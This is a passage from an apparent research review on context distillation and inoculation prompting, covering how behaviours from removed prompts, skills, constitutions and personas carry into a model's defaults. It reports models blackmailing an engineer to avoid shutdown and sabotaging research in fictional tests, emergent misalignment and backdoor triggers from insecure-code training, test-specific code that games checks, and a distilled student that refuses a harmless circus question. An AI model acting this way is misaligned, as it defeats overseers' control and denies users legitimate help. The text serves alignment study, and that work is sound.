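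The formula fits less well in the paper's four main experiments, where the training answers came from elsewhere. Wichers and colleagues compared how strongly each prompt drew out an unwanted behavior before training with how well it suppressed that behavior afterwards. The correlation was 0.90 for a false pattern in restaurant reviews and 0.69 for toxic Reddit replies. It was 0.57 both for agreeing with users' wrong math answers and for writing test-specific code, which passes only the visible test. Three prompts drew out plenty of agreement with wrong answers but barely suppressed it. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct made it much less effective. Other prompts suppressed behavior they had not drawn out. A worked example of test-specific code drew out none from Mixtral before training, yet it was one of the better prompts for suppressing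 such code in that model. None of the prompts drew out any from the base version of Qwen2-7B, but they reduced it there too. This fits the formula only if *k* is well below 1, or if the model learned to follow the prompt partway through training.

### Dropping the context also makes training look like the test

Removing the context from training makes the answer less predictable from the input, and it also makes the training input more like the test input. Both effects make the behavior more likely to become the default, so comparing training with and without the context can't separate them. The two effects would lead to different results in three other comparisons.

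| | Explaining-away account | Conditionalization |
|---|---|---|
| Training with an irrelevant sentence in place of the context | Defaults change as much as with no context | Defaults change less, because the model ties the behavior to the sentence |
| Training with many rephrasings of the context | Defaults hardly change, provided each rephrasing draws out the behavior | Defaults change, because the model finds no fixed wording to tie the behavior to |
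| Testing with a prompt unlike either training input | The context-removed copy keeps the behavior | The context-removed copy loses some of it too |

Researchers have tested irrelevant contexts most often, and the results conflict. Tan and colleagues found that the meaning of the prompt mattered a great deal when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow harmful habit also behaves badly on unrelated questions. A training prompt that described the model as evil largely prevented this, and so did one that said its code often contains subtle errors. A placebo prompt that left out the remark about errors but kept nearly the same wording did not help, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. In another experiment, the flawed code appeared only after a trigger string in the user's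 message. A prompt that described this arrangement largely kept the trigger from working, even without naming the string, while prompts that mentioned no trigger did much less.

Wichers and colleagues also tried unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#" and "Answer in English". These worked much worse than prompts that named the unwanted behavior, so conditionalization can't be the whole explanation, though it may still make a smaller contribution.

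Riché and Warncke looked for that contribution in seven experimental setups, most adapted from the same two papers. The irrelevant sentences, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", suppressed nothing in the Spanish and capitals data. But some of them had a moderate suppressive effect with bad medical advice, insecure code, harmless-looking examples of gaming a grading rule, and toxic Reddit replies. With medical advice, only a chess player persona reduced the broader misalignment, for no obvious reason, and the model still gave bad medical advice. A seventh setup, on code that passes only the visible test, was inconclusive.

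Riché and Warncke found the strongest suppression in the setup closest to context distillation, an adaptation of the two-trait experiment. They prompted a model for answers with two traits, such as French and playfulness, then trained on about 10,000 of those answers with a different prompt. Irrelevant sentences in the training input partly or completely suppressed some traits when the test used a neutral instruction, and completely suppressed both when the test had no added instruction. Explaining away cannot account for this suppression, because an irrelevant sentence does not make playful French more likely.

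It is also hard to reconcile with a *k* close to 1. Part of the reason may be that Riché and Warncke used about six times as many examples as Wichers and colleagues. In this setup, irrelevant sentences suppressed traits more as the training set grew, though Riché and Warncke found no clear trend in the Spanish and capitals setup. They also used smaller models, and most of their results come from a single training run per data point. Many of their trait pairs are correlated, and only about three quarters of the answers to prompts for playful French were in French. So I would trust the overall pattern more than any single comparison.

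The best evidence for conditionalization comes from rephrasing the prompts. Riché and Warncke replaced each fixed inoculation prompt with up to several thousand rewordings. In the two-trait setup, a single fixed prompt had almost eliminated the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. With rewordings, the wanted trait returned and the unwanted one stayed low or rose only slightly. That is what one would expect if the fixed wording had suppressed the wanted trait and the prompt's meaning had suppressed the unwanted one. In most other setups, though, the unwanted trait also returned. For insecure code, rewording completely removed the protection against broader misalignment.

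One weakness of this test is that prompts that mean nearly the same thing can differ a lot in how well they suppress a behavior, as the change from "Behave" to "Respond" shows. A mixture of thousands will include many weak ones, so some return of the unwanted trait would be unsurprising on the explaining-away account too. Riché and Warncke say they can't tell how much rewording removes conditionalization and how much it merely makes inoculation less effective. Rewording also leaves the markers that open and close a system prompt unchanged, and a model can tie its behavior to those.

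They also doubt that the two explanations are separate. They think a prompt that asks for a trait gives the model a head start in tying that trait to the prompt, and once the model has done so, it no longer needs to learn the trait in general. The other traits in the data have no such head start, so inoculation would be a selective form of conditionalization.

Conditionalization, in which a model ties new behavior to the prompt, can't fully explain what happens when a model trains on its own answers with the whole context in place. Riché and Warncke treat prompts that ask for exactly what the data show as a confound, because such prompts leave the model with almost nothing to learn, wanted or unwanted. The copy trained with the context kept is normally in this situation, so it has hardly any new behavior to tie to the prompt. Conditionalization matters when the answers contain something the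 context does not predict.

### Testing with a prompt that neither copy has seen

Most of the evidence on unfamiliar test prompts comes from models trained with the context kept. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice, always under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The smaller model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training prompt. Many other prompts produced rates in between, and Kwon and colleagues wanted to know why some triggered misaligned answers more often than others.

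They compared two measures of how closely a test prompt resembled the training prompt, one based on the text alone and the other on the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally just before it starts to answer. The rank correlation with misalignment was 0.89 for hidden states and 0.67 for text in the smaller model, and 0.77 and 0.51 in the larger. When the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for hidden states and slightly negative for text. So the behavior returns most readily under prompts that the model represents as similar to the training prompt. This fits conditionalization, but two prompts may also have similar hidden states because they ask for the same thing, in which case the behavior's return would be unsurprising under either explanation.

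*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives a clearer example of a prompt acting as a cue. The training prompts contained an invented word that marked the environment as quarantined. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, none of the test prompts produced misaligned answers more than 2 percent of the time. Afterwards, prompts that resembled the training prompts raised the rate, and a prompt that negated the original often did too. A model responding to the prompt's meaning should have treated the negation differently. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs, which is a reason for caution about single-run experiments. A cue doesn't always depend on exact wording, though. In the experiment from *Conditional misalignment* in which models came to identify as Hitler, the behavior returned under slight paraphrases that kept the meaning of the training prompt,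 but not when the researchers deleted "well-known" or "20th-century" from the original.

The most relevant evidence on the context-removed copy is a side result from Riché and Warncke. They trained models on insecure code under Qwen's standard system prompt, which says who made the model and that it is a helpful assistant, and tested them under "You are a helpful assistant." These models were considerably less misaligned than models trained and tested under the second prompt, and the same happened with examples of gaming a grading rule. Neither prompt gives any reason to expect bad behavior, so the difference can't come from a prompt explaining the behavior away. A behavior learned without its original context may still depend on whichever bland prompt replaced that context.

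### Two experiments on agents, with opposite results

Under both explanations, keeping the context during training should weaken the new default. Two papers from November 2026 tested this on agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. In both, the context was a skill, meaning written instructions for a kind of task, such as debugging or checking a numerical result.

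In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each model on full records of real users' sessions in which an agent had loaded a skill and then followed it. They trained another copy on the same records after removing the skill, the request to load it and any talk about it, but keeping the work that followed. They then gave both copies 348 unfinished tasks without the skill text, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared each continuation with one from the original model. For Qwen3-8B, the copy trained without the skill won 82.8 percent of its comparisons, and the copy trained with it won 58.9 percent. For a version of Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 62.4 and 35.1 percent, so training on the full records left the larger model worse than before.

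Much of this gap may exist because the context-kept copies learned to request the skill, rather than because of explaining away. The full records include the step in which the agent asks for the skill, so the outputs were not quite the same in the two conditions. The 8B context-kept copy tried to load a skill in 44.5 percent of the test tasks, compared with 2.6 percent for the context-removed copy. For the 72B model, the rates were 59.5 and 0.9 percent. Requesting the skill is sensible in practice but doesn't help in a test that withholds it. Liu and colleagues also ran each condition only once.

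*AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by placing the skill in the system prompt, so the agent didn't need to ask for it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview worked through tasks with the skills in its prompt, and Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters trained on 512 of the resulting records. Some models trained with the skill text in the input and others without it, but the reasoning, answers and tool calls were identical. In tests without skills on command-line work, web search and software engineering, the models trained with the skill text scored higher in all six comparisons, by 2.15 to 4.01 percentage points.

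Neither explanation predicts this. Each gap is about as large as the variation between repeated tests of a single trained model, so no single gap is strong evidence, but all six are less likely to point the same way by chance. However, the setup favored the context-kept students. An AI agent had revised the skills and selected the training records over several rounds, based on how well earlier context-kept students had done on the same benchmarks. The context-removed students learned from those same records. The scores also measure task success, not how often a student does what the skill describes.

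Chen and colleagues suggest that the skill text helps a student see when a rule applies. In one record, the teacher consults a skill to decide whether a script needs permission to run, and concludes that the script doesn't because another program will run it. A student that can read the skill sees both the rule and its condition. A student without the skill has to work out the condition from the example, and learns to refer to instructions it can't see. Park and colleagues had avoided such references by telling their models not to mention the news. The teacher here was also a different and much stronger model, so the skill could predict only a small part of what the students had to learn. Under those conditions, the explaining-away account would predict only a small advantage for removing the context, which a modest benefit from clearer examples could outweigh.

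*Spilling the Beans* (2025) offers another hint that a context can sometimes help training generalize. The researchers trained models to admit factual errors, then measured how much the models revealed about hidden objectives. Adding a system prompt that told the model to admit factual errors made the training generalize less, as the explaining-away account predicts. But a prompt that gave the model a broad persona of "uncompromising honesty" made it reveal more on two of the four tasks, even though that prompt also gives a model reason to expect honest answers and was also absent at test time. The model may have treated each admission as an instance of honesty in general under the persona prompt, and as following an instruction under the narrower one.

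## Do written principles become default conduct?

Models trained on answers guided by principles, with the principles themselves left out of training, usually follow those principles more closely afterward. How much of the effect carries over is harder to say, because few studies report all three scores needed to calculate the gap closed. Most compare the finished model with the untrained one and give no score for the teacher with the principles in its prompt. Before measuring anything, several also add reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is trained to favor those that score highly.

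### From a polite assistant to a safety prompt

The "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt that Askell and colleagues distilled contains fourteen conversations and no rules. The assistant doesn't resist a harmful request in any of them. To test the prompt's effect, the researchers wrote about 200 comparisons, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and everything else. Each pairs a question with a better and a worse answer. The model passes if log [*P*(*a* | *q*) / *P*(*a*)], which measures how much the question *q* raises the probability of an answer *a*, is higher for the better answer. The model doesn't write any answers itself.

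The prompt improved these scores, and larger models did better with it than smaller ones, even on harmlessness, which the conversations never demonstrate. Distilled models of up to 52 billion parameters did about as well without the prompt as the prompted models did. The paper plots the scores against model size instead of listing them, so readers can't calculate exactly how much of the gap distillation closed.

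A test of toxic language gave a similar result. The models continued 1,000 opening passages, half of them toxic. With no prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. When the opening was harmless, the prompt and distillation reduced toxicity by nearly the same amount. When it was toxic, the reduction grew with model size, and distillation again performed much like the prompt in the largest models. The gap closed on this measure must therefore have been close to 1 for large models.

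In conversations with the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models, human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53 percent of the time. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence of a small loss. They left the unprompted model out of the comparison because it wouldn't have kept to the format of a conversation, so the ratings can't be used to calculate how much of the gap between the unprompted and prompted models distillation closed. But these models had no reinforcement learning, so this is one of the few cases where distillation alone must account for the change in behavior.

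Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) put written principles into the context. A model first answers requests that people wrote to provoke harmful replies. It then criticizes each answer in light of a principle from a short list, the constitution, and writes a revision. Fine-tuning uses the original request and the revised answer but omits the first draft, the criticism and the principle. This is context distillation with an unusually long context, which includes the model's first answer as well as the principle.

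The supervised stage improved the model considerably. Reinforcement learning followed, in which a model compared pairs of answers against the constitution and its choices supplied the reward. *Constitutional AI* reports that crowdworkers preferred the final assistant to models trained on human labels of harmful answers. That preference reflects both stages, so it doesn't show how much training on the revised answers alone had changed the defaults.

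Meta used a much shorter context for Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots it released in 2023. It put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before adversarial requests, then trained the model on its own answers without the line. Meta generated many such lines from templates, with adjectives like "respectful" and "wise". For some requests it also supplied an outline suited to the type of risk. For misinformation, the outline was to refute the false claim, add sourced context and suggest further reading. A safety reward model, which is trained to rate how safe an answer is, scored answers written with an outline higher than answers written with only a general line.

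Distilling the safety line on harmless requests could make the model less useful and more likely to refuse, so Meta applied the method only to adversarial requests. The line could still turn a good answer to an adversarial request into a vague one full of generic concerns. Meta therefore scored the answers written with and without the line, and kept the one written with it only where it scored higher.

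This selection makes it harder to measure how much of the safety line's effect transferred to the student. The student learned that effect only where it was good, so a successful student could outperform a teacher that always had the line in its prompt. Meta's reward-model scores are for the answers used for distillation, while its benchmark results are for finished chatbots that had also had several other kinds of safety training. The 70-billion-parameter version wrote toxic text 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 24.6 percent before any of this training, but the results don't show how much each stage contributed to the drop.

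### When a constitution makes the answers worse

Overcautious answers were a more severe problem with on-policy distillation than they had been for Meta. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that processes images as well as text. Only the teacher received the context, a safety constitution that defined risky requests and gave separate instructions for high-risk and lower-risk ones. Training minimized the reverse KL.

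The student became safer on all six safety tests, but far less helpful. Judges compared its answers with the untrained model's on a set of potentially harmful questions, and the student won only 25 percent of the comparisons on helpfulness. When asked how circuses train elephants, the untrained model listed the techniques and explained why experts condemn them. The student said it couldn't help, called the methods cruel and offered to suggest sanctuaries.

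The student copied much of this from the teacher. Wen and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 50 questions and found that the constitution made the teacher's answers shorter, less varied and more like refusals. Reverse KL, which penalizes answers the teacher would be unlikely to give, then strengthened the tendency. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain kept most of the helpfulness (45.9 percent) but lost the safety gains, and on one test the resulting model did worse than the untrained model, 51.5 against 68.9.

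Their theory of the trade-off treats safety and expressiveness as two directions in the space of possible answers, with a correlation ρ between them. The constitution pushes answers away from an unsafe region without specifying where they should go. If that push dominates training, the movement along the two directions is approximately

toward safety: *K*, and in expressiveness: ρ*K*,

where *K* grows with the distance by which an answer crosses the safety boundary. If ρ is −0.5, every step towards safety costs half a step of expressiveness. If ρ is zero, safety costs nothing. The derivation assumes that ρ is negative, so it describes how such a loss could arise without proving that it arose this way.

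To avoid the loss, Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher to read the constitution without becoming terse. Some training examples put the constitution before ordinary questions and kept the model's original answers. For others, stronger models wrote safe answers using the constitution, and the base model rewrote those answers to a normal length. Wen and colleagues then ran on-policy distillation from this teacher, showing it the constitution only for safety-related questions. Meta similarly limited distillation to adversarial requests.

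The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B, all without the constitution in the prompt. The first two columns give the percentage of comparisons won against the untrained model, which scores 50 by definition. SIUO and MSS-Bench test whether a model recognizes danger that depends on the situation.

| Training | Safety wins | Helpfulness wins | SIUO safety | MSS-Bench safety | VLGuard safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
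| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.9 | 77.3 | 70.4 |
| Fine-tuning on fixed answers, constitution removed | 59.6 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 71.5 | 73.7 |
| On-policy, original teacher | 64.5 | 25.0 | 77.8 | 87.5 | 91.7 |
| On-policy, retrained teacher | 77.8 | 81.3 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 81.1 |
| The same, plus a reward model | 84.2 | 75.3 | 81.4 | 83.6 | 86.3 |

Retraining the teacher restored helpfulness and much more, but the original teacher produced the safest student on MSS-Bench and VLGuard. The gains also depend on the model. On InternVL-3.5-8B, plain fine-tuning without the constitution won 77.7 percent of the safety comparisons, while the full method won 84.2 percent. Plain fine-tuning did slightly better on MSS-Bench.

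The last two rows come close to separating the effect of distillation from that of reinforcement learning. Both use the same optimization procedure, but in the upper row the only signal is the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities. The lower row adds an outside reward for the whole answer, which made Qwen3-VL-4B somewhat safer but somewhat less helpful. On the other two models, it mostly made the results slightly worse. Most of the change in defaults therefore came from the constitution, through the teacher.

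Wen and colleagues also report that the student outperformed its teacher, but they tested the teacher without the constitution, so the result compares only the two models' defaults. Without a score for the teacher with the constitution in its prompt, we can't tell whether the student matched that performance or compute the gap closed. The comparison has some bearing on the explaining-away account, because the teacher trained with the constitution in its input, the student trained without it, and the student had the better defaults. However, the two models also trained by different methods, so the constitution is only one possible reason for the difference.

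### Training on reasoning about absent rules

All the methods so far train the student on answers alone. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that also trains it on reasoning about the rules. The company used it for its o-series, models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Training has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
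2. Put the part of OpenAI's safety specification that fits the type of request into the system prompt, and have the model reason and answer. A reward model that can read the specification filters out poor results.
3. Remove the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Apply reinforcement learning on further requests, with a reward model that can still read the specification.

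The first three steps are off-policy context distillation, with the specification as the context. The training output keeps the reasoning that discusses the specification, so the student is supposed to learn the text of the rules as well as how to apply them. According to OpenAI, this distinguishes deliberative alignment from Constitutional AI, where the written principles help produce the training data but the student never learns what they are.

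OpenAI's example is a request written in a simple letter-substitution code. The user wants an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, writes "Let's check the policy", though its prompt contains no policy, recalls that it shouldn't help people evade the police, and refuses. Students in the *AutoMaster* experiment accidentally picked up a similar habit of referring to instructions they couldn't see, whereas OpenAI intended it.

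In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at both refusing disguised harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look dangerous. OpenAI attributes this partly to the reasoning and partly to direct knowledge of the rules. The published comparison uses finished models, so it combines the effects of distillation, reinforcement learning and generally better reasoning. Isolating the effect of distillation would require scores for the helpful-only model without the specification, the same model with it, and the student after step 3.

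### Has the model adopted the rule or learned to recite it?

A model that recalls a rule before every decision has a new default in one sense, since no one needs to supply the rule. But it may be prompting itself. If so, training has moved the text of the rule into the weights, and the rule still affects conduct only when the model writes it down. For a question *x*, possible reasoning *r* and answer *a*, the probability of an answer is

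*P*(*a* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *x*) · *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*), summed over all *r*.

Training could change how often the model states the rule in its reasoning, how it answers given whatever reasoning it has written, or both. In an invented example, a model recites the relevant rule 2 percent of the time, refuses 95 percent of the time after reciting it, and refuses 30 percent of the time otherwise, for an overall refusal rate of 31.3 percent. If training raises the rate of recital to 90 percent and changes nothing else, the refusal rate rises to 88.5 percent. The model would still refuse only 30 percent of the time if it had to answer without reciting the rule, but someone who looked only at its usual answers would conclude that it had adopted the rule.

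The explaining-away account predicts something close to this outcome. When the student learns to produce the answer, its input includes the reasoning that came before. If that reasoning already states the rule, a refusal is already likely, so training teaches the student little about refusing. The statement of the rule replaces the system prompt as context that stays in training. Reciting the rule is new to the student, so most of the learning should go into that.

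*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) classes deliberative alignment as context distillation and objects to how current methods train on rules. It points out that supervised training gives the rules and the analysis that follows them the same importance. A student model can therefore lower its loss by memorizing the rules' wording as well as by learning to apply them.

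The habit of mentioning the specification carries over almost completely, if one informal account is representative. A researcher who had run deliberative alignment experiments wrote in an online discussion that the teacher's reasoning mentioned relevant parts of the specification 80 to 90 percent of the time, even without filtering, and that the trained student mentioned them in 80 to 90 percent of relevant cases. If the untrained model almost never mentioned them, training closed nearly all of the gap between it and the teacher. These figures don't measure how often either model followed the parts it mentioned.

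There is some evidence that a model's conduct depends on its reasoning. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that o1 does somewhat better on safety when it gets more computation for reasoning. Extra reasoning would not help a model follow a rule that worked entirely as a default, or one that it only had to quote. But longer reasoning also helps a model decode disguised requests, which it has to do however it learned the rule.

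*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. It attributes the unsafe behavior that remains in such reasoning models to the base model, and uses this to make answers safer at inference time. If older defaults can still determine the answer after training, then the recited rules have been added to those defaults without fully replacing them.

But a principle can affect behavior without the model reciting it. In the 200 comparisons that Askell and colleagues used, the model only assigned probabilities to finished answers, so it could not recite a principle first. The distilled models still favored the better answers more often than untrained ones did. Their context contained examples and no rules to recite, which may have made this easier.

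Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, trained a model to reach safe decisions without writing out its safety reasoning. They were concerned that the written reasoning can leak harmful details and show attackers how a model decides. They trained small additions to some of the model's layers to approximate the reasoning's corrective effect. Attacks designed to get around safety training succeeded 43 percent less often than against strong comparison methods. So a model can benefit from safety reasoning without writing it out. This result doesn't establish whether ordinary deliberative alignment achieves the same, because that method never trains the model to do without the text.

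Word overlap is a poor test of whether a model is reciting its constitution. Wen and colleagues measured how many words their students' answers shared with the constitution, as a fraction of all the different words in both texts, and never found more than 0.08. They reasonably concluded that copying the constitution had not caused the short answers, but the measure would miss most recital. If a constitution used 600 different words and an answer consisted of 40 different words copied from it, the overlap would be only 40/600, or about 0.07, and a paraphrase could score even lower.

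A better test would intervene on the model's reasoning. Researchers could make the model answer immediately, or replace the rule it recites with a different one and see which rule the answer follows. The principle has become a default in the stronger sense if the model's conduct stays the same, whereas a change would mean that the conduct depends on the recited rule. Outsiders can try this on GPT-OSS-20B, which has public weights and, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), went through both the supervised and the reinforcement learning stages of deliberative alignment. Ideally, the experiment would also include a copy that went through only the supervised stage.

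Thezvi also objects that, even if the rule had become a complete default, knowing its details differs from following it as its writers would want. On this view, deliberative alignment helps a well-meaning model avoid mistakes within a written framework, and helps a model with other aims better understand the framework it has to get around. Tests of whether a model refuses the right requests can't distinguish these models, since both would usually pass.

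### The same conduct with different reasons

An experiment at Anthropic kept the model's conduct fixed and changed the principles it had read. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce what they call agentic misalignment, in which a model working towards a goal in a fictional scenario does something harmful when given the opportunity, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted harmfully in an average of 22 percent of test runs across scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

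The team generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept only transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced the rate to 15 percent. The team then added a few sentences of principle to the system prompt, generated new transcripts, and removed those sentences before training. The most effective version told the model to be open about its uncertainty, to oppose deception, to work within established rules, and to argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on those transcripts reduced the rate to about 3 percent. The result was similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts. With nearly three times as much text, the rate fell to about 1 percent.

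There is no score for the model with the principles in its prompt, so the gap closed is again unavailable. Filtering left no bad conduct in the training data, so a rougher comparison can use zero as the target. Training on ordinary transcripts moved the model 32 percent of the way from 22 to zero, or (22 − 15)/22, and training on transcripts written with the principles moved it 86 percent of the way. All of this training was supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning during the experiment can't explain the difference.

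Training on filtered ordinary transcripts did so little partly because the model had written them itself and already assigned them high probability. Adding principles to the prompt and then removing them leaves answers that the model would not have written without the principles, even though the final decision is the same. The explaining-away account predicts this. Kutasov and colleagues instead emphasize that the new transcripts discuss the model's values rather than simply passing over the harmful option, and that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions. The two explanations are compatible, since the reasons make up much of the text to which the model had assigned low probability.

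A result in an appendix is more directly relevant to this account. The team also trained the model on well-behaved responses preceded by a prompt that told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and this lowered the rate of misalignment further. The formula from the inoculation experiments predicts this, since the prompt makes good conduct less likely. The method is the reverse of inoculation. It also teaches a model to behave well when told not to, which may explain some of the benefit.

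In one transcript, the model considers whether to falsify performance data and writes that it is "explicitly opposed to deception and must operate transparently within established rules". The removed prompt had used nearly the same words. The model's hidden reasoning was switched off for this training, so it stated these principles in its visible answer. Some of the drop from 15 to 3 percent may therefore come from a habit of stating such principles before acting. The researchers could have tested this by cutting the statements from the transcripts and keeping the actions.

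A second dataset suggests that a model can learn more than a habit tied to one kind of situation. In this dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Claude answered with a relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in its system prompt, and a new instance of Claude then reread the answer alongside the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. The finished training examples leave out the constitution. After training on only 3 million tokens of this data, about 1/28 the size of the largest set of scenarios, the rate of misalignment again fell to about 1 percent, although the test requires the model to act as an agent and the data never shows it doing so.

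Almost all of that effect depended on the rewriting. Without it, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than before training, even though the model had written its first answers with the constitution in its context. Training a model on answers with the context removed changes its defaults only as much as the context had changed the answers, and a principle in a system prompt may change them little. Having a model revise its answer against the principle, as in Constitutional AI, evidently changed them more.

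Training on scenarios like the test reduced misconduct in the test but did not improve the model's conduct in a broader automated audit. Training on the advice data improved conduct in the audit, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behavior of those compared. Anthropic saw a similar limit in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on the artificial scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike those scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

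## Do personas and dispositions become default character?

A rule such as "refuse to give legal advice" specifies how the model should handle one kind of request, while a persona such as "a kind, rather anxious librarian" leaves the model to work out how such a person would answer any request. A persona is easier to distill in one respect, because almost any question brings it out in the teacher's answers. But the student never reads the description, so it has to infer the character from those answers and may learn a simpler one that fits them about as well.

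*Prompt Injection* (Choi, Jo and colleagues, 2022), an early study of distilled personas, used T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, and small talk between people who each played a character described in five sentences. For each new character, a second model invented lines that a conversation partner might say, and context distillation used those lines as its questions. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the real dialogue better, was 11.01 without the description, 8.83 with it and 9.82 after distillation. The paper's score for distillation, calculated from these numbers in the same way as the gap closed, was 0.55, although its prompted and unprompted models were fine-tuned separately and so did not share weights. Training on the description itself closed at most 0.18 of the gap.

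### Eleven characters for three small models

AI companies use what they call character training to shape their assistants' personalities, but they have not published the details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built an open version and used it to give eleven personas to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas include sarcastic, poetic, remorseful and loving assistants, and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The procedure has three stages:

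1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous assistant, for instance, is not afraid to tease people gently.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student answers the same prompts without it. Training on these pairs teaches the student to favor the teacher's answer over its own.
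3. The distilled student writes about itself. It gives 1,000 responses to each of ten requests, such as one for a long encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides. It then trains on all 12,000 texts.

The second stage is context distillation by preference pairs, which pushes the student towards the teacher's answers and away from its own old ones. Because the teacher is a different model, the two answers in each pair also differ in ways unrelated to the persona, and the student may learn those differences too.

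Maiya and colleagues measured the change in character from the models' behavior, because models' self-reports match people's impressions of them poorly. They told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice, and had a judge model guess the choice from the answer. From 25,000 such answers they ranked about 150 traits, using the Elo rating system from chess. The average rank correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had trained on the loving constitution, so models that started out different ended up with much the same character.

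Traits opposed to the persona also fell in the rankings, although the constitutions focus on the desired traits. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. The drop could also come directly from the training pairs, because the student learned to copy the teacher, and a teacher playing a loving assistant isn't arrogant.

Their next test bears more directly on defaults. They added instructions to 500 prompts telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self, and trained a classifier to recognize which of the eleven personas an answer came from. Models with the persona only in the system prompt often reverted to a generic assistant's voice. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity as it writes, preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The character-trained models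 stayed in character most reliably on average, and did better with the introspection stage than without it. A prompted model that drops its persona here is following the instruction, but a trained model has no role in its prompt to drop, so if it remains sarcastic when asked for its real self, sarcasm has become its default.

The contribution of introspection is clearest in a two-turn test. The original model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." The table shows how well the classifier recognized the persona in that second answer, with 1 being perfect.

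| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After distillation alone, an ordinary answer earlier in the conversation often made the model return to its old manner. The introspection stage, in which the model writes about itself, fixed this, but it isn't clear that the writing about itself was the reason. The stage adds 12,000 texts, many of them long conversations, and no comparison model received the same amount of further distillation.

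The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also found the fully trained models more coherent than the prompted ones in 89 percent of comparisons for Llama, 93 percent for Qwen and 57 percent for Gemma. It found them more coherent than the distilled-only models in 75 to 88 percent. GLM 4.5 Air had written the answers that the students trained on, so it may have favored the students.

Scores on five standard tests mostly changed little for the three personas. The main exception was the misaligned persona, which lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.4 to 53.9, perhaps because its constitution calls for misleading advice. But the two benevolent personas also lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 54.7 to about 48.

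### Sounding like Darwin and reasoning like him

A model can take on a character's voice without reasoning from the character's beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared the two in historical personas such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an aether. They presented a false belief of the period as the model's own statement, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depend on the belief.

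After fine-tuning on 300 answers that another model had written in character as a historical person, Llama 3.3 70B passed as that person 98 percent of the time, but it defended the person's false beliefs in only 14 percent of challenges and reasoned from them in 35 percent of follow-up questions. After Open Character Training, the same model defended them 62 percent of the time and reasoned from them 70 percent of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to use the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, fine-tuning moved the person's false beliefs up by 0.05 and character training by 0.12, so even after character training, the more thorough method, the model still represented them as mostly false.

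The two methods use different kinds and amounts of training, so the comparison can't show which part of character training helped. Every test of the trained models also included the persona's system prompt. The results therefore show how deeply a model plays the persona when prompted to, but not how it behaves without the prompt.

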